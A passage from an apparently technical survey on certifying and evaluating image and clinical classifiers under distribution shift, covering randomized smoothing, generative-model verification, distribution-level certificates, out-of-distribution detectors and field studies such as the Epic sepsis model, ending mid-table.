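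They tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 as f:

| Radius | Correct | Correct and certified to this radius | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The percentages date from 2019 and don't indicate what today's networks can achieve, but the ceiling of 3.81σ for 100,000 copies applies to every network.

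A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white or alter 1,000 values by 8 brightness steps each. A change of the same length spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph alters each by less than one step. Camera noise with a standard deviation of one step has a typical length of 1.5, so a certificate with a radius of 1.0 covers almost none of these noisy images. The certificate therefore doesn't prove that the smoothed classifier handles such noise well, although it probably does, because the noise added in smoothing is more than a hundred times as strong.

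Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. For everyday use, Cohen and colleagues take a vote among 100 noisy copies, which takes 0.15 seconds, but at σ = 0.25 the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change g's answer but may be able to make the vote so close that the system usually abstains. An airport would have to decide what to do when its fog warning system abstains.

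### Noise as a tool

Smoothing uses the same sampling as flip-probability estimation, but its noise doesn't have to match the errors of real instruments, so the engineer may choose any σ. The certificate holds however the real errors are distributed, as long as the error in the given input is shorter than R.

However, the guarantee does not apply to f. Suppose f gives a different label in a tiny region at distance 0.1 from x. Nearly all noisy copies miss that region, so g's answer can still have a certified radius of 0.58, even though f fails at 0.1. If x itself lies in such a region, f and g disagree about x. An insurer who rejected an applicant using f therefore can't defend that decision with a certificate for g, because the certificate would only apply if the insurer had used g to make the decision.

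### Rotation, blur and brightness

Many natural changes are far too large for a certificate based on pixel distance. Brightening every value of an ImageNet photograph by a tenth of the full range moves it a pixel distance of 39, though a person would still easily recognize the object. But a single number describes the whole change. Li, Weber and colleagues randomize that number in *TSS*, a 2021 paper on "transformation-specific smoothing". Their smoothed classifier returns the label that f gives most often across copies of the picture with random brightness levels or random amounts of blur.

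The method is simplest when applying a transformation twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Gaussian blur has this property, and its amounts add up when measured by the variance of the blurring function. Suppose the random amounts follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and 99% of the blurred copies get the same label. If a picture already has an extra blur of a, every total amount of blur that can still occur is e^(a/m) times as likely as before, so the share of other labels can grow from 1% to at most e^(a/m) × 1%. This upper limit reaches one half when a is m × ln 50, or about 3.9m, so the most common label stays the same for any smaller extra blur. Li, Weber and colleagues found that exponential noise works better than normal noise for blur.

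Rotation is harder to certify because a computer has to calculate the pixels of a rotated picture from neighbouring pixels in the original. Turning a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30. Li, Weber and colleagues sample many angles and calculate an upper limit on how much the picture can differ between them. On ImageNet, they certified that 30.4% of the pictures would be classified correctly at every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

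Such a certificate covers changes described by a formula, and real changes may not follow that formula exactly. Tilting a camera rotates the picture but also brings new background into its corners, and a badly focused lens doesn't blur exactly like a Gaussian function.

### Letting a network learn the change

No simple formula describes how snow or fog changes a photograph. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore use a generative model, a neural network G that learns the change from pairs of original and altered images. G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, and produces an altered version of x. Changing z changes the result, for example by adding or removing fog. The perturbation set is every image that G can produce from x when the norm of z is at most δ.

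A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one network with input z and try to prove that the label is correct for every allowed z. Unlike a smoothing certificate, a successful proof applies to the original classifier and has no sampling error.

Generators often end in sigmoids, which are S-shaped curves, so the verifier can't split each unit into an "on" and an "off" case. Wu and colleagues begin with rough straight-line bounds around each curve. If the verifier finds a counterexample that the true curve rules out, they add a bent line that separates the curve from that point and run the verifier again. This refinement increased the average provable δ in all ten combinations of generator and classifier they tested, for example from 0.139 to 0.157.

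They then took the first 100 correctly classified test images for each kind of change and counted how many the verifier could prove safe within 20 minutes each:

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | Shear (slanting the digit) | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
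| CIFAR-10 photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to find the changes a network is especially vulnerable to. Comparing rows is risky, however, because each change has its own generator, and a δ of 0.2 may produce a slight change with one generator and a drastic change with another. The images without a proof also include those on which the verifier ran out of time.

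The second problem also affects their comparison of training methods. Two classifiers correctly labelled 78.7% and 79.5% of the generator's sheared digits, but the verifier proved 37.0% of the first classifier's test cases and 73.8% of the second's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the first is much less robust, but it may instead be harder to verify, as some networks are. The clearest result is that training with the expected kind of change helped most, raising accuracy on these digits to 96.5% and the proved share to 86.6%.

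#### Only as good as the generator

Wu and colleagues admit that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generative model. If a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, and a person can look at the image to see whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced nonsense. A successful proof provides no image to check, so if the generator never learned to produce dense fog, a person can't tell from the result that the proof doesn't cover it.

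Wu and colleagues cite Wong and Kolter, who proved that a well-trained generator of this type produces, with high probability, an image close to the real altered one. The generated image still differs slightly from the real one, and the certificate covers only the generated one. Wu and colleagues also accept that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

The "real-world" shifts in the title are artificial. Wu and colleagues created the altered training images by adapting the code that Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote for their corruption benchmark, so the generator learned to imitate simulated fog. To learn real fog, it would need photographs of the same scene in clear and foggy weather, which Wu and colleagues say may be costly to collect.

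The "dist shift" benchmark in the annual verification competition comes from this method. The verifier has to prove that a classifier still recognizes a handwritten digit when a generator shears it. Brix and colleagues list networks with 342,000 to 855,000 parameters and 792 inputs, which is consistent with the 784 pixels of a digit plus eight latent variables. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 several tools proved many of the tasks in less than 30 seconds, so the computation is practical for networks of this size. Despite its name, the benchmark tests a perturbation set around individual digits and doesn't measure accuracy on a new population.

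### When every case moves a little

A guarantee for a new population has to bound the classifier's accuracy on the population as a whole, since no list of individual images describes it. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives such a bound for every population within a certain Wasserstein distance of the old one. This distance is the average change needed to turn each input in the old population into its match in the new one, using the matching that makes the average smallest.

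Their classifier adds random noise to each input once and classifies the result, without a vote. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and a Wasserstein distance of at most d,

accuracy on the new population ≥ accuracy on the old population − (2Φ(d/2σ) − 1).

The last term is the largest possible difference between the classifier's answers on noisy copies of two inputs at distance d. Its curve flattens as d grows, so a mix of a few large changes and many small ones can't do more damage than making a change of the same average size to every input.

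Suppose an airport replaces its humidity sensor, and the new readings differ from the old ones by one point on average. If the classifier adds noise of two points to the humidity and is 94% accurate with the old sensor, it is at least 94 − 19.7 = 74.3% accurate with the new one. Noise of five points would reduce the possible loss of accuracy to 8 points but would probably lower the starting accuracy. Unlike the certificates for single inputs, this one allows some readings to be badly wrong. For example, the new sensor could match the old one 95% of the time and be 20 points off the rest of the time.

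On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified accuracy under changes of colour, brightness and saturation. Computing a certificate for the whole population took about 25 seconds, not much longer than the 15 seconds Cohen and colleagues needed for a single CIFAR-10 image. In one variant, the classifier keeps only one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it. This removes any change in colour balance, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% however large the change.

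The definition of distance excludes many shifts. Kumar and colleagues allow a match only between cases with the same label. If the coast has more fog than the inland airport, some cases have no match, so the distance is infinite. The colour certificates also require every new image to be an exactly recoloured version of an old one. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed distance measures may not suit more complicated changes, and leave weather patterns to future research.

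### When the mix of cases changes

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares how likely each case is in the two populations. It is 0 if every case is equally likely in both and 1 if no case can occur in both. If P and Q have probabilities p(z) and q(z) for each combination z of input and label, the distance H satisfies

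H² = 1 − Σ √( p(z) q(z) ).

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Their guarantee covers any bounded measure of loss. For the error rate, it simplifies to

new error ≤ sin²( arcsin √(old error) + arccos(1 − H²) ),

as long as √(old error) is at most 1 − H². The formula needs only the error on the old population, so it works for any classifier. Weber and colleagues used it to certify EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, on ImageNet.

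Suppose 1% of hours are foggy inland and 10% on the coast, and the change is purely a label shift. The Hellinger distance is 0.156. If the classifier's error is 6% inland, the guarantee limits it to 20.4% on the coast. The true maximum for this kind of shift is 14.5%, which the classifier would reach if it were wrong in every foggy hour. The guarantee is looser because it covers every shift of the same size, as Weber and colleagues point out. An engineer who knows that only the frequency of fog has changed doesn't need the guarantee and can calculate the coastal error from the error rates in foggy and clear hours. If these are 20% and 5.9%, the error on the coast will be 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5.9% = 7.3%.

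In one experiment by Weber and colleagues, the guarantee is almost exact. The training digits from 0 to 4 are green and those from 5 to 9 are red, so a classifier can learn to rely on colour alone. The researchers then mix in digits with the colours swapped. If 10% of the digits have swapped colours, the distance is 0.23, and a classifier with no errors on the training population is guaranteed to have an error of at most 10%, which is exactly the error rate of a classifier that uses only colour.

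In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) object that the Hellinger distance reaches its maximum as soon as two populations no longer overlap. A new scanner that gives every image a faint tint never seen before would have this effect, even if the tint were harmless. Small changes in many readings also add up. Suppose a classifier with 6% error uses ten readings that follow independent normal distributions. If one reading shifts by half a standard deviation, the error is guaranteed to be at most 23%. If all ten shift by that much, the guaranteed maximum rises to 71%.

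The objection is fair, but the Wasserstein certificate has the opposite weakness. It covers the tint but not more frequent fog.

### Is the real change covered?

Each method extends a guarantee to changes or networks that earlier methods can't handle, but using it requires knowing something about the change that can't be learned from the classifier.

| Method | What it makes possible | What someone has to know |
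|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Worst-case guarantees for very large networks | The input error is shorter than R |
| Transformation-specific smoothing | The same for large, visible changes | The change follows the formula |
| Learned transformation | Proofs for changes without a formula | The generator can produce every real change |
| Wasserstein certificate | A minimum accuracy when inputs move | How far they move on average, and that labels stay equally common |
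| Hellinger certificate | A maximum error when the mix of cases changes | How much the two populations overlap |

The last column is easiest to fill in when the same case appears in both forms. An airport can run its old and new humidity sensors side by side for a few weeks and average the differences. The two readings in each pair come from the same hour and so have the same label, which makes this average an upper limit on the Wasserstein distance, apart from sampling error. Kumar and colleagues did much the same in their experiments, either creating a shift of known size or measuring the average change to each image.

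Images from two hospitals don't form such pairs, because the hospitals treat different patients. Matching a batch of images from one with a batch from the other would greatly overstate the distance, since even two batches from the same hospital contain no identical images. Weber and colleagues write that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is still largely an open problem.

Ben-David and co-authors' bound contains a term, λ, that depends on the labels at the coastal airport. The Hellinger guarantee has no such term, because its distance already includes any change in the relation between readings and labels. To measure that distance, however, the airport's owner also needs labels from the coast, unless she assumes that part of the relation has stayed the same. If she had enough labelled readings to estimate the distance, she could count the classifier's mistakes directly.

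## Testing on uncurated images and recognizing unfamiliar inputs

Counting a classifier's mistakes on real inputs requires no distance measure or model of how the inputs changed. But someone has to collect the inputs and decide which to keep, and that decision can affect the score as much as the classifier does.

### Photographs by blind people

In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari introduce VizWiz-Classification, a test set of 8,900 photographs covering 200 ImageNet classes. They started with 39,189 photographs that blind people had taken and sent to sighted helpers to learn what was in them. Each photograph already had five captions. The researchers kept those where at least two captions mentioned one of 218 ImageNet classes, asked crowdworkers to mark the objects they could see, and dropped classes with fewer than four images.

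They tested 100 networks on it in 2023. The best one labelled 57.2% of the photographs correctly, compared with 87.0% on ImageNet. Most of this 30-point gap remains on photographs that people had judged free of flaws, where the same network reached 59.7%. On those with flaws such as blur, bad framing or rotation, it reached 51.8%. The two groups overlap, because some judges reported a flaw where others saw none, so flaws probably lower accuracy by more than these eight points.

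The selection probably makes the score higher than it would be for blind people's photographs in general. It excluded pictures too blurred for the caption writers to name the object, and pictures of things outside the chosen classes, which an ImageNet network can't label correctly. More than three quarters of the original photographs are missing from the test, so the 57.2% doesn't show how often an app built on this network would have helped its users.

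Across 90 networks, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet-C's artificial corruptions was associated with only 0.56 points more on VizWiz-Classification's flawed photographs. Networks with a defence such as adversarial training had almost no effective robustness on the new photographs (0.1 points), while those trained on more data had 3.7 points. This agrees with Taori and co-authors' findings on other real shifts.

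### Images from a web search

An easier way to get uncurated images is to type a class name into a search engine and treat the name as the correct label. Lymperaiou, Thomas and Stamou (2023), in *Fine-Grained ImageNet Classification in the Wild*, downloaded 50 Google images for each of several kinds of cat and tested standard networks on them without checking the labels.

Wrong labels can lower the score. For example, the search terms included "angora cat", although ImageNet's Angora class is a rabbit. Lymperaiou and colleagues acknowledge that when two classes are often confused, the cause may be the classifier or the labels. But a search engine tends to rank typical pictures first, which may make the test images easier to classify than the photographs people upload.

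Seven of the tested networks, including three versions of the widely used DenseNet, got every image wrong. Networks of this kind recognize cats well on ImageNet, so a mistake in preparing the images seems more likely than a complete failure on pictures from the web.

### Images kept because a network failed

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. They deleted every picture that the network labelled correctly, and every one where it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. From the rest, they chose clear, valid images by hand. For dragonflies, they kept 80 of 81,413 pictures. The photographs are unaltered and are adversarial only in how the researchers selected them. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

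ResNet-50 scores about zero on ImageNet-A by construction. More surprisingly, other networks did almost as badly. DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of the images correctly, whereas ordinary networks usually exceed 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of these classes. The networks of 2019 evidently shared many weaknesses. Adversarial training raised another network's accuracy only from 1.3% to 2.7%, and lowered its accuracy on normal pictures from 89.2% to 81.9%. Larger networks did somewhat better, at up to 9.4%. These scores are too old to be much of a guide to current networks.

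A score of 2% did not mean that a network failed on 98% of real photographs. Selecting photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong also makes comparisons with it unfair. Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of photographs, including 8% that both misclassify. On a test set made from the first network's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 20%. Using the second network's failures instead would reverse the scores.

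### Known objects and unknown ones

The photographs in VizWiz-Classification and ImageNet-A show objects that the networks had learned to recognize, but in unfamiliar settings, so each photograph still has a correct label. When a cat-and-dog classifier receives a picture of an airplane, both of its labels are wrong, and the best it can do is signal that the picture belongs to neither class. Researchers call both kinds of input "out-of-distribution". They call labeling the first kind correctly generalization, and recognizing the second kind detection.

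Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with recognizing familiar objects whose appearance has changed. A system that flags every blurred dog as unfamiliar doesn't help someone who needs it identified as a dog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested outlier exposure, a popular way to improve detection that trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images. It made a CIFAR-10 network better at detecting most kinds of unknown object but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known objects whose appearance had changed.

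### How a detector works

Most detectors are additions to a classifier that someone has already trained. They work in three steps:

1. Compute a score s(x) that should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones.
2. Choose a threshold t, usually the value that 95% of familiar test inputs reach.
3. Raise an alarm if s(x) is below t.

The simplest score is the highest class probability. A network computes a number z for each class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

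pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If a network's scores for three classes are 4, 1 and 0, the highest probability is 94%. If they are 1, 1 and 0, it is 42%, because two classes are tied. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) found that the threshold for two ImageNet networks was 38%, so neither input would be flagged as unfamiliar.

Researchers usually set the detector's threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses. Papers usually call this share the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" because they count familiar inputs as positives. A higher threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also causes more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

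The 5% false-alarm rate applies only to inputs like those used to set the threshold. If a hospital sets the threshold on clean scans and then buys a noisier scanner, the rate may be much higher.

### Two stronger scores

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, which are the numbers in its last layer before the class scores. The engineer computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary within classes. For an input with features e(x), the score is

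s(x) = − min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis score is minus the squared distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest class, scaled by each feature's usual variation. A deviation of two units adds 4 to the squared distance if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.16 if it is 5. A newer version, Mahalanobis++, first rescales every feature vector to the same length.

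The other score, NegLabel, is for networks that match images with text, such as CLIP. The engineer supplies the names of the known classes and a long list of other names. If K is the image's total similarity to the known names and N its total similarity to the others, then

s(x) = K / (K + N).

A picture of a pickle may resemble "cucumber" more than any other known class, but its score falls if "pickle" is on the list of other names.

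No score is best everywhere. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tried 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Several of the top scores worked best on the originally trained version and much less well on some of the others. Detection tended to improve with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, but declined slightly beyond that.

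### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of a system's inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of them with 5% false alarms. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and the detector catches 95. Of the 9,900 familiar inputs, 495 also cause an alarm. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%.

At an airport with hourly readings, this would mean more than 500 alarms a year, or about ten a week, and one or two of those ten would be right. The duty officer might soon ignore them. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to catch the same 95% with a false-alarm rate below 1%.

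The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. When they make up 10% of the total, 68% of alarms are correct, but at 0.1% fewer than 2% are. The AUROC is the same in all three cases, so a buyer can't tell from it how many alarms will be false. The detector is more useful as a filter, because in the 1% example only 5 of the 9,410 inputs that pass are unfamiliar.

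### ImageNet-O and the trouble with unknown objects

Testing a detector requires images of things outside the known classes. Along with ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. They removed the 1,000 standard classes and kept images that a ResNet-50 still assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They then selected 2,000 of these images by hand.

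The researchers chose these images because the ResNet-50's highest class probability did not mark them as unfamiliar, so the method was bound to fail for that network. It also failed for other networks of the time, which scored between 16% and 21% on a measure where guessing gives 16.7%.

Detectors have improved much since then. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large ImageNet classifier, with the same 21 kinds of score on many sets of unfamiliar images. The table gives the result of the best score on each of five sets, with the threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms.

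| Unfamiliar images | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The 18.0% for ImageNet-O may be about as good as possible. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 of its images and found that about 20% showed an object from a standard class. For example, "pickle" was supposed to be an unfamiliar class, but some of its pictures fit the standard class "cucumber". A perfect detector would let nearly all such images pass, and the test would count them as missed. In three other popular test sets, more than half of the images had this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore built NINCO, whose images they checked one by one.

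#### The newest benchmark

Fi-ImageNet-1k, from September 2026, takes its unfamiliar images from ImageNet itself. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues then examined 2,597 images that had no class after the relabelling. They confirmed that 655 showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish that was labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Another 962 contained an object from one of the classes, and the rest remained unclear.

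These images are difficult because of how they were selected. The people who first labelled ImageNet mislabelled every one of them, and 55% show a close relative of the class in the original label. Detectors also can't rely on differences in photographic style, since the images come from the same collection as the familiar ones. The 65% therefore shows how badly detectors handle look-alikes, not how many unfamiliar inputs they would miss in ordinary use. If all unfamiliar inputs were this hard, only 7% of alarms in the 1% example would be correct.

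The best network, which matches images with text, still missed 51% of the images. To get this result, the researchers asked a language model for 20 things similar to each known class but outside ImageNet's classes, then ran NegLabel with the roughly 19,600 resulting names. In all these comparisons, they picked the best combination after seeing the results, so an engineer who has to choose in advance should expect to miss more.

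### Uncertain, unusual or new?

Li and colleagues argue that better formulas cannot solve the problem, because the scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different population. The highest class probability measures how confident the network is in its choice among the known labels, and the Mahalanobis score measures how unusual the features are. Training a network only to tell cats from dogs also does not require it to learn what distinguishes airplanes from both.

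Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several known objects, so the network is unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with unfamiliar ones, scores based on uncertainty had an AUROC of only about 60%. They also found that networks were as confident about pictures of striped patterns, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about familiar images. The Mahalanobis score failed, with an AUROC of 54%, when a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats.

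Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much a better score could achieve. Even with this information, which no real detector has in advance, the classifier's AUROC on one hard dataset stayed more than 5 points below perfect for the largest network they tried. Their claim that this error is irreducible for any method based on the features is too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't.

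They also found that keeping only the feature directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images will appear can't choose the right directions in advance.

Several obvious remedies have the same weakness:

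- **More certainty about the network's parameters.** Some methods measure how much plausible versions of a network disagree. With more training data the versions agree more, but an airplane is still neither a cat nor a dog.
- **An extra class for "anything else".** Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice.
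- **A model of how common each input is.** Suppose familiar readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of −2 is rare among familiar readings, so this method may raise an alarm. But such a reading is about 400 times rarer still among unfamiliar ones.

#### How far the criticism goes

Krumpl and colleagues found that the highest class probability separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones with an AUROC of 91% when the network had labelled the familiar images correctly, but only 68% when it had mislabelled them. So this score doesn't reliably distinguish difficult images from new ones. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, had an AUROC of 90% in both comparisons. The objection about uncertainty therefore doesn't apply to every score, although GRAM still measures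 how unusual an input is for the network.

Some apparent failures of detectors are mistakes in the test. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 33%, worse than guessing, to a set of scanned documents in which the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been part of the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 91%. A check of 24 standard pairs of datasets raised only one warning, for a pair that is hard to tell apart, so this mistake doesn't seem to be common. Balachandran thinks these results reinforce those of Li and colleagues. In tests without the mistake, a classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar class usually separated it almost perfectly, while detectors without such examples did worse.

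Results on Fi-ImageNet-1k point to the same missing information. When Rozumnyi and colleagues put the correct names of the unfamiliar objects on NegLabel's list, the best network missed only 6% of the images, compared with 51% for the list from the language model. Its features were good enough to tell the images apart, but it needed the right names. This supports the central argument of Li and colleagues, but it also suggests a partial workaround, since a list of names is much easier to obtain than photographs of everything that might appear.

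The criticism explains why no score works for every kind of unfamiliar input. But a score that measures the wrong thing can still work well when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones, as with the plants from iNaturalist.

### What an alarm can and cannot do

A system can respond to an alarm by withholding its answer, asking a person or switching to a safe state. This can prevent some wrong answers from doing harm, but it doesn't make the classifier's predictions more stable, or more accurate on inputs that raise no alarm.

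A small measurement error can change a classifier's prediction even when the input is familiar. For example, suppose a rule answers "poor" when humidity is above 95%, and the sensor error is one point. At a reading of 95.1%, the flip probability is 46%. The training data may contain hundreds of such readings, in which case a detector that looks for unusual readings would not flag this one. Han and co-authors found that confidence scores such as the highest class probability are a poor guide to robustness against noise, although that probability might be low so close to the boundary.

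Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether the scores can detect wrong answers on familiar images. GRAM, one of the best and most consistent scores at detecting unfamiliar images, had an AUROC of 50% on this task, which is no better than guessing. The highest class probability had an AUROC of 85%, though it was one of the weaker scores at detecting unfamiliar images.

Conversely, an unfamiliar input can have a very stable prediction. If a cat-and-dog classifier places a picture of an airplane deep inside the region for dogs, noise will almost never change the answer, and a verifier may be able to prove that no small change can. A detector that flags the picture as unfamiliar gives the user a reason to distrust an answer that would pass both tests.

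## Studies of classifiers in use

A classifier's ordinary answers, like a detector's alarms, do good only if the people who receive them respond sensibly. Studies of classifiers in use therefore measure the classifier together with the people and procedures around it. Researchers rely on five designs, listed here in rising order of how much they can establish about the effects of using a classifier: incident reports, retrospective tests at a new site, silent trials, prospective observation and randomized trials. The classifier's own mistakes are easier to isolate in a silent trial than in the two stronger designs, because nobody acts on its answers.

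### An alert that reviewers had already cancelled

On 20 October 2025, a weapon detection system called Omnilert flagged 16-year-old Taki Allen outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding a bag of crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of the evening:

- **7:04:** The system issues an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06:** Two school safety managers and a police department official review the alert and cancel it.
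- **7:17:** The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct.
- **7:23:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police then handcuffed Allen at gunpoint, AFRO reported. The classifier had made a mistake, but the reviewers corrected it within two minutes. The harm came from people then relaying the cancelled alert to the police as a report of an armed person.

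An incident report can trace such a chain of events, but it can't show how often the system raises false alarms. Even the cause of a single alert can be hard to establish. According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education concluded that Allen's hand movement, not the bag, had triggered the alert. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general also found no bias, although Allen's family and others had called the system racially biased. One alert can't settle whether false alarms are more common for Black students, because that would require counts for each group.

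The school could have discovered the false alarms before installation by testing the system on a second dataset, such as footage from its own cameras, which would show students holding phones, drinks and snacks. Noise sampling might have shown that the alert was unstable, but not that it was wrong. A proof was not feasible because a harmless hand is as hard to specify in pixels as a tumour. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would at best have sent the image to a person for review, which happened anyway. None of these tests involves the principal or the police, so none could have revealed that a cancelled alert might still bring armed officers to the school, though a drill might have.

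### Sepsis warnings at another hospital

In a retrospective test, researchers run a classifier on records that a new site already holds and compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Such a test is cheap and puts nobody at risk, but someone has to work out the correct labels from the records.

The best-known example is a model from Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. In 2021, Andrew Wong and co-authors tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Epic had reported an AUROC of 76% to 83% for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, but the researchers found 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those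 patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay.

The researchers also changed the labels, so the gap doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost in the move to a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but addressed a less useful question.

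The second dataset revealed that alerts came too late only because the researchers labelled it differently from Epic. With Epic's labels, another hospital might well have confirmed the company's figures. Noise sampling would have missed the problem, since an alert can be stable and still be useless because the doctor has already started treatment. A verifier could easily handle a model this simple, but nobody can specify in advance which combinations of readings must lead to a warning. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have flagged little, because these were ordinary hospital patients. Reading the list of inputs would have helped more, because it included the use of antibiotics, which Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name among the likely causes of the poor results in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

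A model's performance at one new site may not hold at others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the Epic sepsis model with AUROCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. Across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

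### Running a classifier in silence

In a silent trial, the classifier receives live inputs, but the clinicians don't see its outputs. This tests the classifier on whatever inputs arrive, including those with missing values or new file formats, without affecting anyone's treatment.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC was 90% in development but 50% in the silent trial. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the format of the images. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 85% and 91% on two further sets of silent-trial data.

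A detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the new image format, because the difference was visible in the images. It would have had more trouble detecting a change in the infants' ages or the affected side, since each infant could look familiar even if the mix had changed. A second dataset would have revealed the drop if it came from the same clinic and period as the silent trial, but not if it consisted of older images in the old format. Noise sampling and proofs around the old images would not have shown how the classifier performed on the new format.

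Hospitals also use silent trials, or "shadow mode", as a safety step before installing a classifier. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial of a British system that analysed chest X-rays. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and lack formal guidance. A silent trial can't show whether doctors would ignore the system's answers, trust them too much or need them sooner.

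### Watching a system that people use

Prospective observation follows a classifier from the day people start to act on it. Wong and colleagues used it to study the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which each hospital had first adjusted to its own past patients. The study covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each system, they found the score threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

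| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
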